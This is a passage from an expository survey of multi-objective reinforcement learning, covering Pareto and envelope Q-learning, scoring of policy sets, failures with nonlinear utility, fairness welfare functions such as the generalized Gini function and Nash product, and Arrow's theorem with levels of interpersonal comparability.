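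In Deep Sea Treasure, the three-step treasure is worth (1.8, −1.9) from the square the submarine reaches after its first step. The agent multiplies this vector by 0.9 and adds (0, −1) to get (1.62, −2.71) at the start. It computes the vectors for the other distant treasures in the same way and keeps them all.

If the owner picks (1.62, −2.71) from the finished set, the agent reverses the calculation to carry out the choice. After the first step, it subtracts the reward (0, −1) from the chosen vector and divides by 0.9 to get (1.8, −1.9). It then looks for an action whose set contains that vector, and repeats the process until it reaches the treasure.

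The agent can explore by preferring actions whose sets contain many vectors or dominate a large region. In Shah and Jeewa's experiments, Pareto Q-learning found nine of the ten policies and settled after 60,000 steps. The outer loop needed about 150,000 steps for each of its 11 settings. However, a table of sets takes a lot of memory, and Shah and Jeewa could not run the algorithm on Four-Room.

### One network for all weights

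Large problems need a neural network instead of a table. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) trained a single network that takes a state and a weight vector **w** and outputs a value vector for each action. After training, the network provides a policy for any weights without further learning.

Earlier networks of this kind updated the estimate for **w** by looking only at the network's other estimates for the same **w**. The *envelope update* of Yang and colleagues also searches the estimates for other weights **w**′. The new evidence is

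**y** = **r** + γ**Q**(s′, a*, **w**′*), where a* and **w**′* maximise **w** · **Q**(s′, a, **w**′).

Suppose the owner weighs two objectives equally. For these weights, the network's best estimate in the next state is (4, 4), which scores 4. For weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent has already found a policy worth (10, 2), which scores 6 under equal weights. The older update uses (4, 4), so the agent has to find the better policy again, while the envelope update uses (10, 2) immediately.

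Yang and colleagues proved that repeating the exact update makes the estimates converge to the best attainable utility for every **w**. They measured the distance between two sets of estimates as the largest difference in utility, and showed that each update multiplies this distance by at most γ. They did not prove that the vectors themselves converge, because at some weights two different vectors are equally good.

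The agent can't search every possible weight, so it searches a sample. The best vector can also jump as the weights change, which makes training difficult. Yang and colleagues therefore begin training with a loss that measures the squared distance between the predicted vector and **y**, and gradually shift to one that measures the difference in utility. They tested the algorithm on Deep Sea Treasure, a fruit-picking task, a dialogue system and the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, where it achieved about twice the utility of the older update on average. Like the outer loop, it is limited to the convex coverage set.

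### Scoring a set of policies

The most common score for a set of policies is its *hypervolume*, the size of the region of points that are at least as good as a reference point but no better than some policy in the set. The reference point is chosen to be worse than every result. With two objectives, the region is a union of rectangles. With a reference point of (0, −50), the policies for the nearest and farthest treasures cover an area of about 777, and all ten policies cover 801.8. The linear outer loop therefore reached 97% of the possible hypervolume with two of the ten policies.

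*Expected utility* is instead the average utility obtained by drawing weights at random and choosing the best policy in the set for each draw. The table compares two pairs of van plans. Plans A and B have values (10, 0) and (0, 10), and plans C and D have values (4, 4) and (6, 3).

| Plans | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 21 | 300 | 7.5 |
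| C and D | 33 | 222 | 4.7 |

Moving the reference point reverses the ranking by hypervolume. With the nearer point, C and D score higher, although an owner with linear utility would never choose either of them over the better of A and B. Expected utility avoids this problem, but it depends on the assumed distribution of weights and, in this form, assumes linear utility. Researchers also report *sparsity*, which measures the gaps between neighbouring policies. A set whose policies are all crowded together can get an excellent sparsity score.

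None of these scores measures whether an agent does what its user asks. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that takes weights as input and compared it with two agents that ignore them. They used versions of Tetris, Snake and a team battle game, each with three objectives, and tried 30 weight vectors in each. An ordinary single-reward agent, which behaves the same way whatever the user requests, had the highest hypervolume and expected utility in two of the three games. In the battle game its hypervolume was 1.33, against 0.37 for the agent that takes weights.

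An agent that ignores requests can score well because its one way of playing may beat everything a more flexible agent does, and small variations between episodes are enough to produce a set of results. The usual formula for expected utility adds to the problem because it credits the agent with the best result in the set for each weight vector, even if the agent produced that result in response to a different request. Some researchers use "expected utility" for a stricter measure that scores only what the agent did when it received those weights.

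De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose a separate measure of *controllability*, the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the return on it, which ranges from −1 to 1. In Tetris, the correlations for the three objectives were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.70, so raising an objective's weight usually increased its return. In Snake, they were −0.16, −0.66 and 0.96, and raising the weight on eating the remains of dead snakes tended to make the snake eat fewer of them.

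The measure does not assess how well an agent plays, since an agent can respond correctly to every request and still play badly. The correlation can also be low even when the agent responds correctly. In the concave version of Deep Sea Treasure, only two policies are ever optimal, so most changes of weight should have no effect.

### Failures with nonlinear functions

Much of the evidence against vector Q-learning with nonlinear functions comes from problems small enough to solve by hand. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) uses one called Space Traders, in which a ship travels from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg, the ship can take a slow indirect route that always succeeds, a faster direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or an instant teleport that succeeds 85%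 of the time. The owner wants the fastest policy whose overall chance of success is at least 88%, and judges policies by their averages over many trips, as under SER.

The best policy is to go out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. Going out indirectly and returning directly also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units. Vector Q-learning found the best policy in only one of 20 runs and settled on the slower one in 13.

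The agent fails because it chooses its return route using only the information available at planet B. From B, the direct route succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the owner's requirement, and it is faster than the indirect route, so the agent always plans to return directly. With a direct return, only an indirect outward trip keeps the overall chance of success above 88%. To choose the indirect return after a direct outward trip, the agent would have to account for the trips that never reached B.

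Noise in the estimates made matters worse, and two of the 20 runs ended with a policy that missed the 88% requirement. When Ding and colleagues reduced the noise by gradually lowering the learning rate to zero, the agent chose the same wrong policy in all 20 runs. They also tried three changes to the method. The first subtracts a point on the success objective when a ship is lost. The second keeps statistics on whole trips, including those that never reach B. The third commits to a complete policy before each trip.

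| Method | Correct runs, constant learning rate | Correct runs, falling learning rate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Q-learning | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Judges planet B in isolation |
| Penalty for a lost ship | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 at a constant rate after the addition of one extra state |
| Statistics on whole trips | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 after the time costs of the two legs changed places |
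| Choosing a whole policy in advance | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 | The number of policies grows exponentially |

The last method avoids the error at planet B, so its six failures at a constant learning rate come from noise alone. It works here because there are only nine deterministic policies. Three actions in each of ten states would give 59,049.

Nonlinear utility functions can also mislead an agent in a deterministic environment. Vamplew and colleagues call one such problem *value function interference*. In their example, the utility of (x, y, z) is 2x − yz. One initial action leads to a state where the agent can choose between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), each with a utility of 9. The other leads to (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. The first action is better, but the agent picks between the two tied choices at random, so its estimate for that action drifts towards their average, (7, −3, −3).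 This average has a utility of only 5, so the agent switches to the worse action.

Breaking ties by a fixed rule reduced the share of trials with wrong results by almost 30 percentage points, but did not eliminate them. The agent's preferred action still changed as its estimates improved, which mixed the two outcomes in the same way. Making one of the tied outcomes worse by 0.0001 removed the tie and almost all the errors.

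If an agent's utility is linear, interference can't mislead it, because the average of two equally good vectors is equally good. Interference is a particular risk with functions that treat people equally, because they give the same score to mirror-image outcomes, such as those of van plans A and B.

In a one-step version of the example, one action leads at random to one of the two outcomes worth 9. An owner who judges each run separately, as under ESR, should still prefer that action. At learning rates of 0.7 or lower, all but one of the trials ended with the wrong choice.

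The third problem is overestimation, which is common in Q-learning with neural networks. An agent that overestimates every entry by the same amount still ranks its actions correctly if its utility is linear, but may not if its utility has a threshold. Suppose the submarine's owner wants the most valuable treasure within 13 steps, and one policy is worth 18.5 but takes 14 steps. If the agent overestimates every entry by 2.5, the 14 steps look like 11.5, and the agent ranks that policy first instead of eighth.

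Vamplew and colleagues measured this effect on the ten policies of DST-Mixed by adding errors of up to 5 to the true values and making 1,000 choices for each size of error. With equal errors on every entry, linear utility led to no mistakes. The threshold function led to many mistakes even when the errors were small, and when they were large, almost every choice was a mistake. The Tchebycheff function fell in between. When the errors differed between policies, linear utility also led to mistakes, but far fewer than the threshold function did.

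When owners judge each run separately, one remedy is to learn the whole distribution of returns. Another is to use the step-by-step reward signal of Kim, Suh and colleagues, which avoids interference but does not provide the vector estimates that let an agent be used with several utility functions.

### Work on simulated robots since 2025

Recent research with neural networks mostly assumes linear utility and tries to cover the full range of weights with less training. Many of the test problems come from MO-Gymnasium, which has been a common benchmark collection since 2023. In its harder tasks, simulated robots hop, walk or swim, and the objectives include speed and low energy use.

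Better networks can provide some of the progress that researchers had sought from new algorithms. *Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) starts from CAPQL, Lu and colleagues' algorithm that rewards spreading probability over actions, and changes little except the network. It rescales the network's inputs, internal signals and weights to keep them in a steady range, and trains the network to predict the distribution of the weighted return instead of an average vector.

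Over seven robot tasks, Momba's hypervolume was about 132% higher than CAPQL's and about 35% higher than that of PGMORL, the next best method, which trains many separate policies. On Ant, a four-legged robot, Momba took 100,000 steps to match the final result that PGMORL reached after 48 million. Enlarging CAPQL's original network did not help. Predicting a distribution was the most important change. An old-style network that did this equalled or beat the new design without it. Comparisons between earlier algorithms may therefore have depended partly on their networks.

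A second line of work reuses experience. Each stored step contains a reward vector, so an agent can learn from it under weights other than those it was following at the time. A popular method is to *relabel* a step with weights that match the trade-off the agent achieved. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with four algorithms on nine tasks. Relabelling harmed 19 of the 36 combinations, helped one and made no clear difference to the other 16.

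Suppose the user asks a hopping robot to save energy, and it shuffles forward and falls over. Relabelling treats the shuffle as what the user wanted. After many such episodes, the network has trained on only a narrow range of weights. In the combinations that relabelling harmed, relabelled agents fell below 90% of the normal agent's utility for an average of 69% of all possible weights.

Bonin and colleagues found that training on a blend of 75% requested weights and 25% achieved weights cut the 69% to 6% and restored normal performance in 16 of the 19 harmed combinations. On one hopping task, relabelling all of the steps was disastrous, but relabelling half of them did no harm. Keeping a minority of the original requests seems to be enough for training to cover the whole range of weights.

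Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for more reward functions than any user would request. They adapted a method that prepares an agent for every possible reward. One network, B, turns each state into a list of features. Given a reward function R, the agent averages B times R over stored steps to get a code **z**, and a second network, F, estimates the value of an action as

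Q(s, a, **z**) = F(s, a, **z**) · **z**

The agent serves a user by setting R to that user's weighted sum of the objectives. The original method did poorly on multiobjective problems because it trained on random codes, few of which resembled anything a user would want. Chen and colleagues instead computed codes from random weights and small batches of stored steps, which kept the codes relevant but varied. They also added a loss based on the observed reward vectors.

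On six robot tasks with up to five objectives, the resulting agent came first or close to first on both hypervolume and utility, and it beat every rival for most weights. It did almost as well when trained on only a few weight vectors, one for each objective alone and one with equal weights, while its two strongest rivals got noticeably worse. In another test, an agent trained on a hopping task with two objectives could serve users who cared about three or four objectives, including the height of its jumps, without retraining. It needs only the new rewards for steps it has already stored, so its owner can add a criterion later.

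## Welfare functions and fair policies

Designers of a controller that serves two villages have to choose a welfare function before training starts, whereas an agent that takes weights as input lets its owner set the trade-off. Economists narrow the choice of welfare function by stating requirements that a fair one should meet, and researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) have adopted three of these requirements.

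### Three requirements

Let **v** list how well each user fares under a policy, and let W be the welfare function. Weng sets out the requirements as follows.

- **Efficiency.** If **v** Pareto-dominates **v**′, then W(**v**) > W(**v**′). Plan C, at (4, 4), must score higher than plan E, at (3, 3).
- **Equal treatment of equals.** Reordering the entries leaves W unchanged. This is the anonymity condition again, and it forces plans A and B to score the same.
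- **The Pigou-Dalton principle.** A transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one raises W, as long as it does not reverse their ranking. Moving one point from the first village to the second turns plan D's (6, 3) into (5, 4), which must score higher.

Equal treatment applies to users who do not differ in relevant ways. Yu, Siddique and Weng relaxed it in 2023 with a method that gives some users a known priority and treats the others equally.

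### From the sum to the minimum

The *sum* of the entries meets the efficiency and equal treatment requirements, but transfers between entries don't change it. For example, (10, 0) and (5, 5) have the same sum.

The *minimum* depends only on the worst-off user. Plans D and E both score 3, although D dominates E. With three villages, a transfer that turns (2, 6, 10) into (2, 7, 9) doesn't change the score either. Neither kind of improvement ever lowers the minimum, but both can leave it unchanged, so it meets the efficiency and Pigou-Dalton requirements only weakly.

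*Leximin* fixes this by breaking ties. It compares the worst-off users first, then the second worst-off if those are equal, and so on. It ranks D above E and meets all three requirements. However, no gain to others can make up for even a tiny loss to the worst-off user. Weng points out that leximin ranks (1, 1, …, 1) above (0, 100, …, 100), which many people would dispute.

The *generalized Gini function* (GGF), which the economist John Weymark described in 1981, gives everyone some weight. It sorts the entries from lowest to highest, v₍₁₎ ≤ v₍₂₎ ≤ …, and adds them up with positive weights that decrease:

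G(**v**) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎, where w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

The GGF treats users equally because its weights depend on rank, not identity. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, transferring one point from the better-off village to the worse-off one raises the score by 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. As all the weights except w₁ shrink towards zero, the GGF approaches the minimum.

The *Nash product* multiplies the entries together. It comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, and it gives the same ranking as the geometric mean or the sum of the logarithms. The ranking depends on the percentage change for each user. Switching from C to D gives the first village 50% more service and the second 25% less, and 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, so D scores higher. Any zero entry makes the product zero, so (10, 0) and (5, 0) score the same. The product also makes little sense for negative values.

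The *power means* form a family that includes several of these functions:

Wₚ(**v**) = ((v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Fan and colleagues note that the Pigou-Dalton principle holds for every p below 1. Some researchers use a version called *α-fairness*, which ranks outcomes the same way when p = 1 − α.

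The table applies these functions to the van, assuming that the dispatcher must settle on a single plan.

| Function | A or B | C | D | E | Best plan | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 9 | 6 | A or B | Efficiency, equal treatment |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | C | Equal treatment; the others weakly |
| Leximin | 0, then 10 | 4, then 4 | 3, then 6 | 3, then 3 | C | All three |
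| GGF (3/4, 1/4) | 2.5 | 4 | 3.75 | 3 | C | All three |
| Nash product | 0 | 16 | 18 | 9 | D | All three, for positive values |
| Power mean, p = 1/2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.37 | 3 | D | All three |

Each function also presupposes that the villages' scores are comparable in some way, and the Nash product presupposes less than the others.

### What the requirements leave open

The GGF and the power mean in the table both meet all three requirements, yet they select different plans. *Lorenz dominance* shows how far the requirements go by themselves. The Lorenz vector of a distribution is its list of running totals, starting with the worst-off user:

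L(**v**) = (v₍₁₎, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎, …, v₍₁₎ + … + v₍ₙ₎)

One distribution Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's. This happens exactly when some combination of swapping users, making Pigou-Dalton transfers and giving somebody more turns the worse distribution into the better one, with at least one step that is not a swap. Any function that meets the three requirements must therefore agree with Lorenz dominance. Lorenz dominance, like Pareto dominance, leaves some pairs of distributions unranked.

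The Lorenz vectors of the van's plans are (0, 10) for A and B, (4, 8) for C, (3, 9) for D and (3, 6) for E. Only E is dominated, and Pareto dominance had already ruled it out. The requirements make A and B equally good but don't otherwise rank the remaining plans. To choose among them, the designers have to decide how much total service they would give up for the worse-off village. Plan D provides one point less total service than A, and plan C provides two points less.

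The designer makes that decision implicitly by choosing the parameters. If w is the GGF's weight on the worse-off village, the best plan is A or B when w is below 4/7, D when w is between 4/7 and 2/3, and C when w is above 2/3. For the power means, it is A or B when p is above about 0.86, D when p is between −1 and about 0.86, and C when p is below −1. A designer who chooses p = 0.9 satisfies every requirement but leaves one village without any service.

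Randomising removes the disagreement if policies are judged by expected service, as under SER. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin gives the value vector (5, 5) and the Lorenz vector (5, 10), which dominates the Lorenz vectors of all five plans. Every function that meets the three requirements therefore ranks this random choice first.

Perny, Weng and colleagues made Lorenz dominance the basis of their 2013 work on approximating large sets of policies. In 2024, Michailidis and colleagues used Lorenz dominance to train the Lorenz Conditioned Network, a neural network that learns a set of fair policies.

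### Early experiments with fair agents

Weng tested the GGF on a simulated junction with eight lanes. The standard agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, which learned to minimise the average waiting time over all lanes. For the fair agent, Weng adapted the same algorithm to optimise the GGF approximately. Because the aim is to reduce waiting, the largest weight goes to the lane with the longest wait. Over 20 runs, the average wait was 420.72 simulator steps for the standard agent and 427.05 for the fair one, an increase of only 1.5%, and the fair agent spread the waits much more evenly across the lanes. A test on one junction doesn't establish how large the increase would be elsewhere.

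Siddique, Weng and Zimmer developed the theory in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They proved that stationary policies suffice to maximise the GGF of expected returns. They also found that the fairest policy may depend on the starting state, whereas an ordinary MDP has one policy that is best from every start. Suppose the first village gets ten points on the way to a crossroads from one start, and the second village gets them from another. The fair choice at the crossroads is to help the village that got nothing, so it depends on the start. Siddique and colleagues also adapted three deep learning algorithms to the GGF, and later researchers have used agents trained this way as a baseline.

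Fan and colleagues maximised the expected Nash welfare of individual runs, which makes memory essential. In one of their examples, one of n users gets a point at random, and the agent then gives a point to everyone except one user it chooses. An agent that remembers who got the first point can leave that user out, so everyone ends up with one point and the Nash welfare is 1. A stationary policy leaves out the right user with probability only 1/n. Otherwise somebody ends up with nothing and the Nash welfare is 0, so the policy's expected Nash welfare is 1/n.

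Their algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, is vector Q-learning with a welfare function in place of the utility function. Fan and colleagues state that its estimates always converge, but their proof wrongly assumes that an update shrinks the largest difference between any two tables of estimates by at least the factor γ. Suppose that the two options in the next state are worth (10, 1.01) and (1, 10) in one table, and (10, 1) and (1.01, 10) in another. No entry differs by more than 0.01. But the option with the larger Nash product is (10, 1.01) in the first table and (1.01, 10) in the second, and these differ by almost 9 in each entry. An update can therefore magnify a tiny difference when two options have nearly equal welfare, and such near-ties also cause value function interference.

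The algorithm still did well in two simulations, averaged over 50 runs. In one, a taxi carried passengers between several pairs of places, and each pair counted as a user. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare. The best linear weights gave the highest total and the lowest Nash welfare, because the taxi kept to the easiest routes. A simple rotation that served one pair at a time came close to Welfare Q-learning, but only after a search found the best switching interval, 227 steps.

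In the other simulation, an agent gathered gold, gems and swords. When the researchers raised the reward for swords to 50, the agent with linear weights switched to swords and neglected gems, while the agent that maximised Nash welfare gathered much the same mixture as before.

### Whether linear weights can find a fair policy

The theorem in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that fair policies stay within the CCS holds only if policies may randomise, and its proof for the GGF shows why. The proof starts by writing the GGF as the lowest of several weighted sums, one for each way σ of assigning the weights to the users:

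G(**v**) = minσ **w**σ · **v**

Plan D's weighted sum is 5.25 when the first village has the weight of 3/4 and 3.75 when the second has it, so its GGF is the smaller value, 3.75. For each assignment of the weights, the CCS contains a policy that maximises the weighted sum. This is the proof's basis for concluding that some policy in the CCS maximises the GGF.

That last step fails if the dispatcher must choose a single plan. Plan A is best when the first village has the larger weight, with a score of 7.5, and plan B is best when the second village has it. But a plan's GGF value is the lower of its two scores, which is 2.5 for both A and B. Plan C has a GGF value of 4, yet it is not in the CCS. The proof covers each assignment of weights separately, and a policy that is best for one assignment can score very low under another.

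If policies may randomise, the minimax theorem implies that the fairest point is also the best point for some average of the different assignments of weights. For the van, averaging (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4) gives equal weights, for which the fair coin is optimal.

However, a CCS that lists only A and B doesn't include the coin. Designers therefore have to either keep every policy that is optimal for some weights or mix the policies in the set. If they only computed the GGF of each listed policy and kept the best, they would end up with A or B.

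Kim and colleagues give an example of the same problem with the Nash product. One action yields (1, 4) and the other yields (3, 1). The best policy takes the first action with probability 7/12, for expected returns of about (1.83, 2.75). The linear weights that fit this solution are the reciprocals of the returns, about 0.545 and 0.364. Under those weights both actions score 2, so every policy is optimal, and a search over linear weights can find the right weights but still return the wrong policy.

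### Sets of fair policies

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies* also presents three algorithms that each train one network for many settings of the GGF's weights. The first replaces the weighted sum in the envelope method with the GGF. The second adds the accumulated rewards to the state, and the third also lets the agent randomise.

To motivate the use of memory, the paper describes an agent that has already collected (10, 0) and should therefore choose (0, 10) over (5, 5). The example shows that an agent should consider total rewards when it plans, but not that its policy needs memory. If the agent always arrives with (10, 0), a stationary policy that takes (0, 10) does just as well. The 2020 result on stationary policies implies that memory adds nothing when policies are judged by their expected returns and the agent may randomise. Memory can help an agent that chooses its actions deterministically.

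The researchers compared their algorithms with three others on a conservation problem with two species, a grid with three resources and an online store with seven products. Over five training runs for each problem, their algorithms had the highest GGF scores. On the grid, two of the other algorithms also collected similar amounts of each resource, but only because they collected little of anything. Evenness alone is a poor measure of fairness because it does not meet the efficiency requirement, since it ranks plan E equal to plan C.

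The paper presents the weights as users' preferences, which can be misleading. One test used the weights (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) for the two species. The GGF requires weights in descending order, so (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) define the same function once sorted. A user can choose how strongly to favour whichever species is doing worse, but equal treatment prevents them from favouring a particular species.

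### Fairness from recorded data

Kim and colleagues designed FairDICE to learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, because trying out unfair policies on real people is undesirable. It maximises the sum of uᵢ(kᵢ), where kᵢ is user i's expected return and uᵢ is a concave function such as the logarithm. It also penalises policies that visit states and take actions at rates that differ greatly from those in the data.

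During training, each user gets an implicit weight equal to the slope of uᵢ at kᵢ. With the logarithm, this is 1/kᵢ, so an extra point for a user with a return of 2 counts twice as much as one for a user with a return of 4. The algorithm adjusts the weights, so the designers don't have to search for them. The penalty also removes the ties in the two-action example, because only one of the tied policies fits the data best.

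In the building with four rooms and three goals, the data came from 300 runs of an agent that moved at random. FairDICE reached a Nash score, the sum of the logarithms, of −10.77. The policy that maximised the total return scored −17.33, worse than the random agent's −16.10. On five simulated robot tasks with two objectives each, FairDICE matched or beat three other methods, even though the researchers tried 30 sets of weights for each of those methods and kept the best Nash score.

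A replication study, *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), extends the tests to 100 objectives, image inputs, data biased towards one objective, and negative rewards. Negative rewards are an important test because the logarithm of a negative return is undefined.

### Making an existing policy fairer

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* starts from an agent that is already trained to maximise a total and leaves its network unchanged. A second network learns to estimate how much each action would add to the GGF, given the rewards so far. The agent then multiplies its original probability for each action by an exponential factor:

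π′(a | s, **R**) ∝ π(a | s) exp(Q(s, **R**, a) / β)

Here **R** is the accumulated reward, Q is the second network's estimate, and a smaller β makes the correction stronger. If two actions have original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and Q/β is 2 higher for the less likely action, that action's probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.65.

Although the paper argues for SER, its central theorem concerns ESR, so that is what the method optimises.

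In one test problem, an agent harvests four crops on a grid. The table shows average results for agents based on PPO and A2C, two common learning algorithms.

| Agent | Total reward | Worst crop | Best crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on the total | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| The same agent after adjustment | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO, trained on the GGF | 483 | 52 | 203 |
| A2C, trained on the GGF | 614 | 0.00 | 613 |

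The adjustment raised the total and reduced inequality a little, but the best crop still supplied 90% of the reward and the worst remained close to zero. A likely reason is that the second network's estimates are based on the agent behaving much as before, so they omit benefits that an action could bring only under a new long-term plan. Training on the GGF from the start produced a much more balanced harvest with PPO but reduced the total by almost a third, and it failed completely with A2C. The adjustment worked better in the conservation problem, where the adjusted agents kept the populations more balanced than the agents trained on the GGF did.

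### Interchangeable people

The problem becomes much simpler if the users are alike. In *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) studied a platform that allocates shared resources among many participants, as a taxi company does among its drivers. They proved that if the participants are interchangeable, a policy that ignores their identities and maximises their average return also gives the fairest result.

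The proof averages over all relabellings of the participants. Suppose the van had only plans A and B. Relabelling the villages turns "always use A" into "always use B". An equal mixture of the two gives each village the average, 5. Equal treatment means that A and B have the same welfare, and if the welfare function is concave, the mixture has at least as much. So for any policy there is an identity-blind policy that is at least as fair and has the same average. An identity-blind policy gives everyone the same expected return, so only the average is left to maximise.

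The theorem covers the GGF, the minimum and the power means with p of 1 or less. It concerns expected returns, so drivers may still earn different amounts in a particular week. It also fails if the participants differ. Plan D breaks the symmetry of the van problem, because no plan gives (3, 6).

In the taxi problem, a policy may specify how many drivers should take each action but not which drivers. In a simulation of four zones in Midtown Manhattan with ten taxis, Tu and colleagues assigned the actions at random. The average score was 72.18 and the GGF was 70.64, so the drivers fared almost equally. Always assigning the lowest-numbered taxis first gave a similar average but a clearly lower GGF.

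Two of their comparisons show that an obviously even-handed rule can produce poor results. In a problem with five deteriorating machines, replacing each machine in turn gave a GGF of 11.87, compared with 12.96 for their learning agent and an optimum of 13.77. Dividing the repair budget equally did not produce the best outcome even for the machines in the worst condition.

In a larger taxi simulation based on New York trip records, the objective combined the platform's revenue with the GGF of drivers' earnings. With 60 taxis, a rule that gave the next passenger to the lowest-earning driver scored 260, compared with 421 for the learning agent. This comparison is less controlled because only the agent could change prices.

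### Fairness to whom?

Drivers earn money and care if others earn more. Much of the other work on fair MORL involves no such people. Kim and colleagues seek a fair balance between a robot's speed, height and energy use. Fan and colleagues interpret the reward vector's entries as users' welfare, but also mention balancing a car's speed against its passengers' comfort.

When the objectives are one owner's criteria, a welfare function is just a utility function with an unusual shape. The efficiency requirement still makes sense, but the other two may not match the owner's preferences. Preferring plan A is not unfair, because energy saving is a criterion rather than a person.

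The choice also depends on the units. If the owner measured energy saving in units twice as large, the GGF with weights of 3/4 and 1/4 would select D instead of C, although nothing about the van had changed.

Weng notes that when objectives are treated as criteria, non-linear aggregation is usually called *compromise programming*. "Compromise" or "balance" describes the robot experiments better than "fairness" does. The experiments are still evidence that the algorithms can maximise a concave function, which is the same computational task whether the objectives are criteria or people's welfare.

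The conservation problem is harder to classify. The two entries of its reward are the population densities of the sea otter and the northern abalone. Both species are endangered, and otters eat abalone. A conservation agency has good reason to avoid a policy that lets either species die out, but no particular reason to want equal densities. Population density also doesn't measure how well any individual animal fares.

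The same reward vector can represent one owner's criteria or several people's welfare. In the online store, the agent chooses which of seven products to advertise, and each entry of the reward counts the sales of one product. If one company owns all seven, it has no reason to want equal sales except as a business strategy. If seven independent sellers use the store, each entry measures what one of them gains from the agent's decisions, and a seller whose product the agent never advertises has grounds to complain.

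## Comparing one person's reward with another's

To decide whether one village's gain justifies another's loss, a planner has to compare the two, and the reward vector contains no rule for doing so. Economists use the term *interpersonal comparability* for the extent to which such comparisons are meaningful.

The van's owner can supply the missing comparison by choosing between plans. If the owner is indifferent between plan C, at (4, 4), and plan D, at (6, 3), then around these plans two points of speed are worth one point of energy saving. If we record energy saving in units a tenth the size, the plans become (4, 40) and (6, 30). The owner is still indifferent between them, and two points of speed are now worth ten of energy saving.

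When the entries are the welfare of two villages, the first village prefers D and the second prefers C. Each village's choices can reveal how it ranks its own outcomes, and even how large one of its gains is relative to another, but not how its gains compare with the other village's. A dispatcher who picks D is expressing an opinion about the trade-off, and either village may dispute it. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) draws the usual conclusion that the unit of one person's utility is arbitrary and unrelated to the unit of anyone else's.

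### Arrow's theorem and Sen's reply

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked what a group can decide without any such comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), Arrow saw no sense in adding one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. The only information in Arrow's model is therefore how each person ranks the options. The theorem says that with three or more options and at least two people, no rule for combining these rankings meets all of the following conditions:

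- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings and always produces a ranking of the options, with no cycles.
- If everybody prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y.
- The social ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA).
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

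Majority voting fails the first condition because it can produce a cycle, as it did when the three councillors voted on plans A, D and C. Arrow proved that every other rule also fails at least one of the conditions.

Amartya Sen replied in 1970 that Arrow's rules use too little information. Sen let them use numerical utilities, but this alone turned out not to help. Suppose the numbers are meaningful only within each village, so that the unit and zero of each village's scale are arbitrary. The first village scores C and D at 4 and 6. Changing the unit and zero can turn these scores into any other two numbers in the same order, such as 0 and 100. The scores therefore show only that the first village prefers D, which is information Arrow's rules already used. Comparing the sizes of one village's gains would require a third plan, which IIA rules out, as Roberts (2006) points out in *Social Choice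 Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*.

Acceptable rules exist if a planner can compare people, either by saying that one village is worse off than the other or by saying that one gains more than the other loses. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information of this kind the most promising way to avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem.

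### Four levels of comparability

Hall and colleagues set out which welfare functions each kind of comparison permits. Their results apply to rules that rank at least three outcomes and work for any scores people might have. The results assume three axioms. The *Pareto principle*, which concerns unanimous preferences, and IIA carry over from Arrow's theorem, with scores in place of rankings. The third axiom, *continuity*, requires that tiny errors in the scores never reverse the ranking of outcomes that are far apart in social value.

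The axioms imply that one continuous function of people's scores represents the whole social ranking. Anonymity is optional. The form of the function depends on which changes to people's scales should not affect the ranking. Hall and colleagues work with costs, so the table translates their results into rewards, with vᵢ as person i's score.

| Comparability | Changes that must not matter | What a planner can compare | Resulting function |
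|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal level | The same increasing function applied to every score | Who is worse off | The minimum |
| Cardinal non-comparability | aᵢvᵢ + bᵢ, with a separate unit and zero for each person | Gains within one person's scale | The Nash product of gains from a benchmark |
| Cardinal unit | avᵢ + bᵢ, with a common unit and separate zeros | One person's gain with another's loss | A weighted sum |
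| Cardinal full | avᵢ + b, with a common unit and zero | Both levels and gains | The average plus an inequality term |

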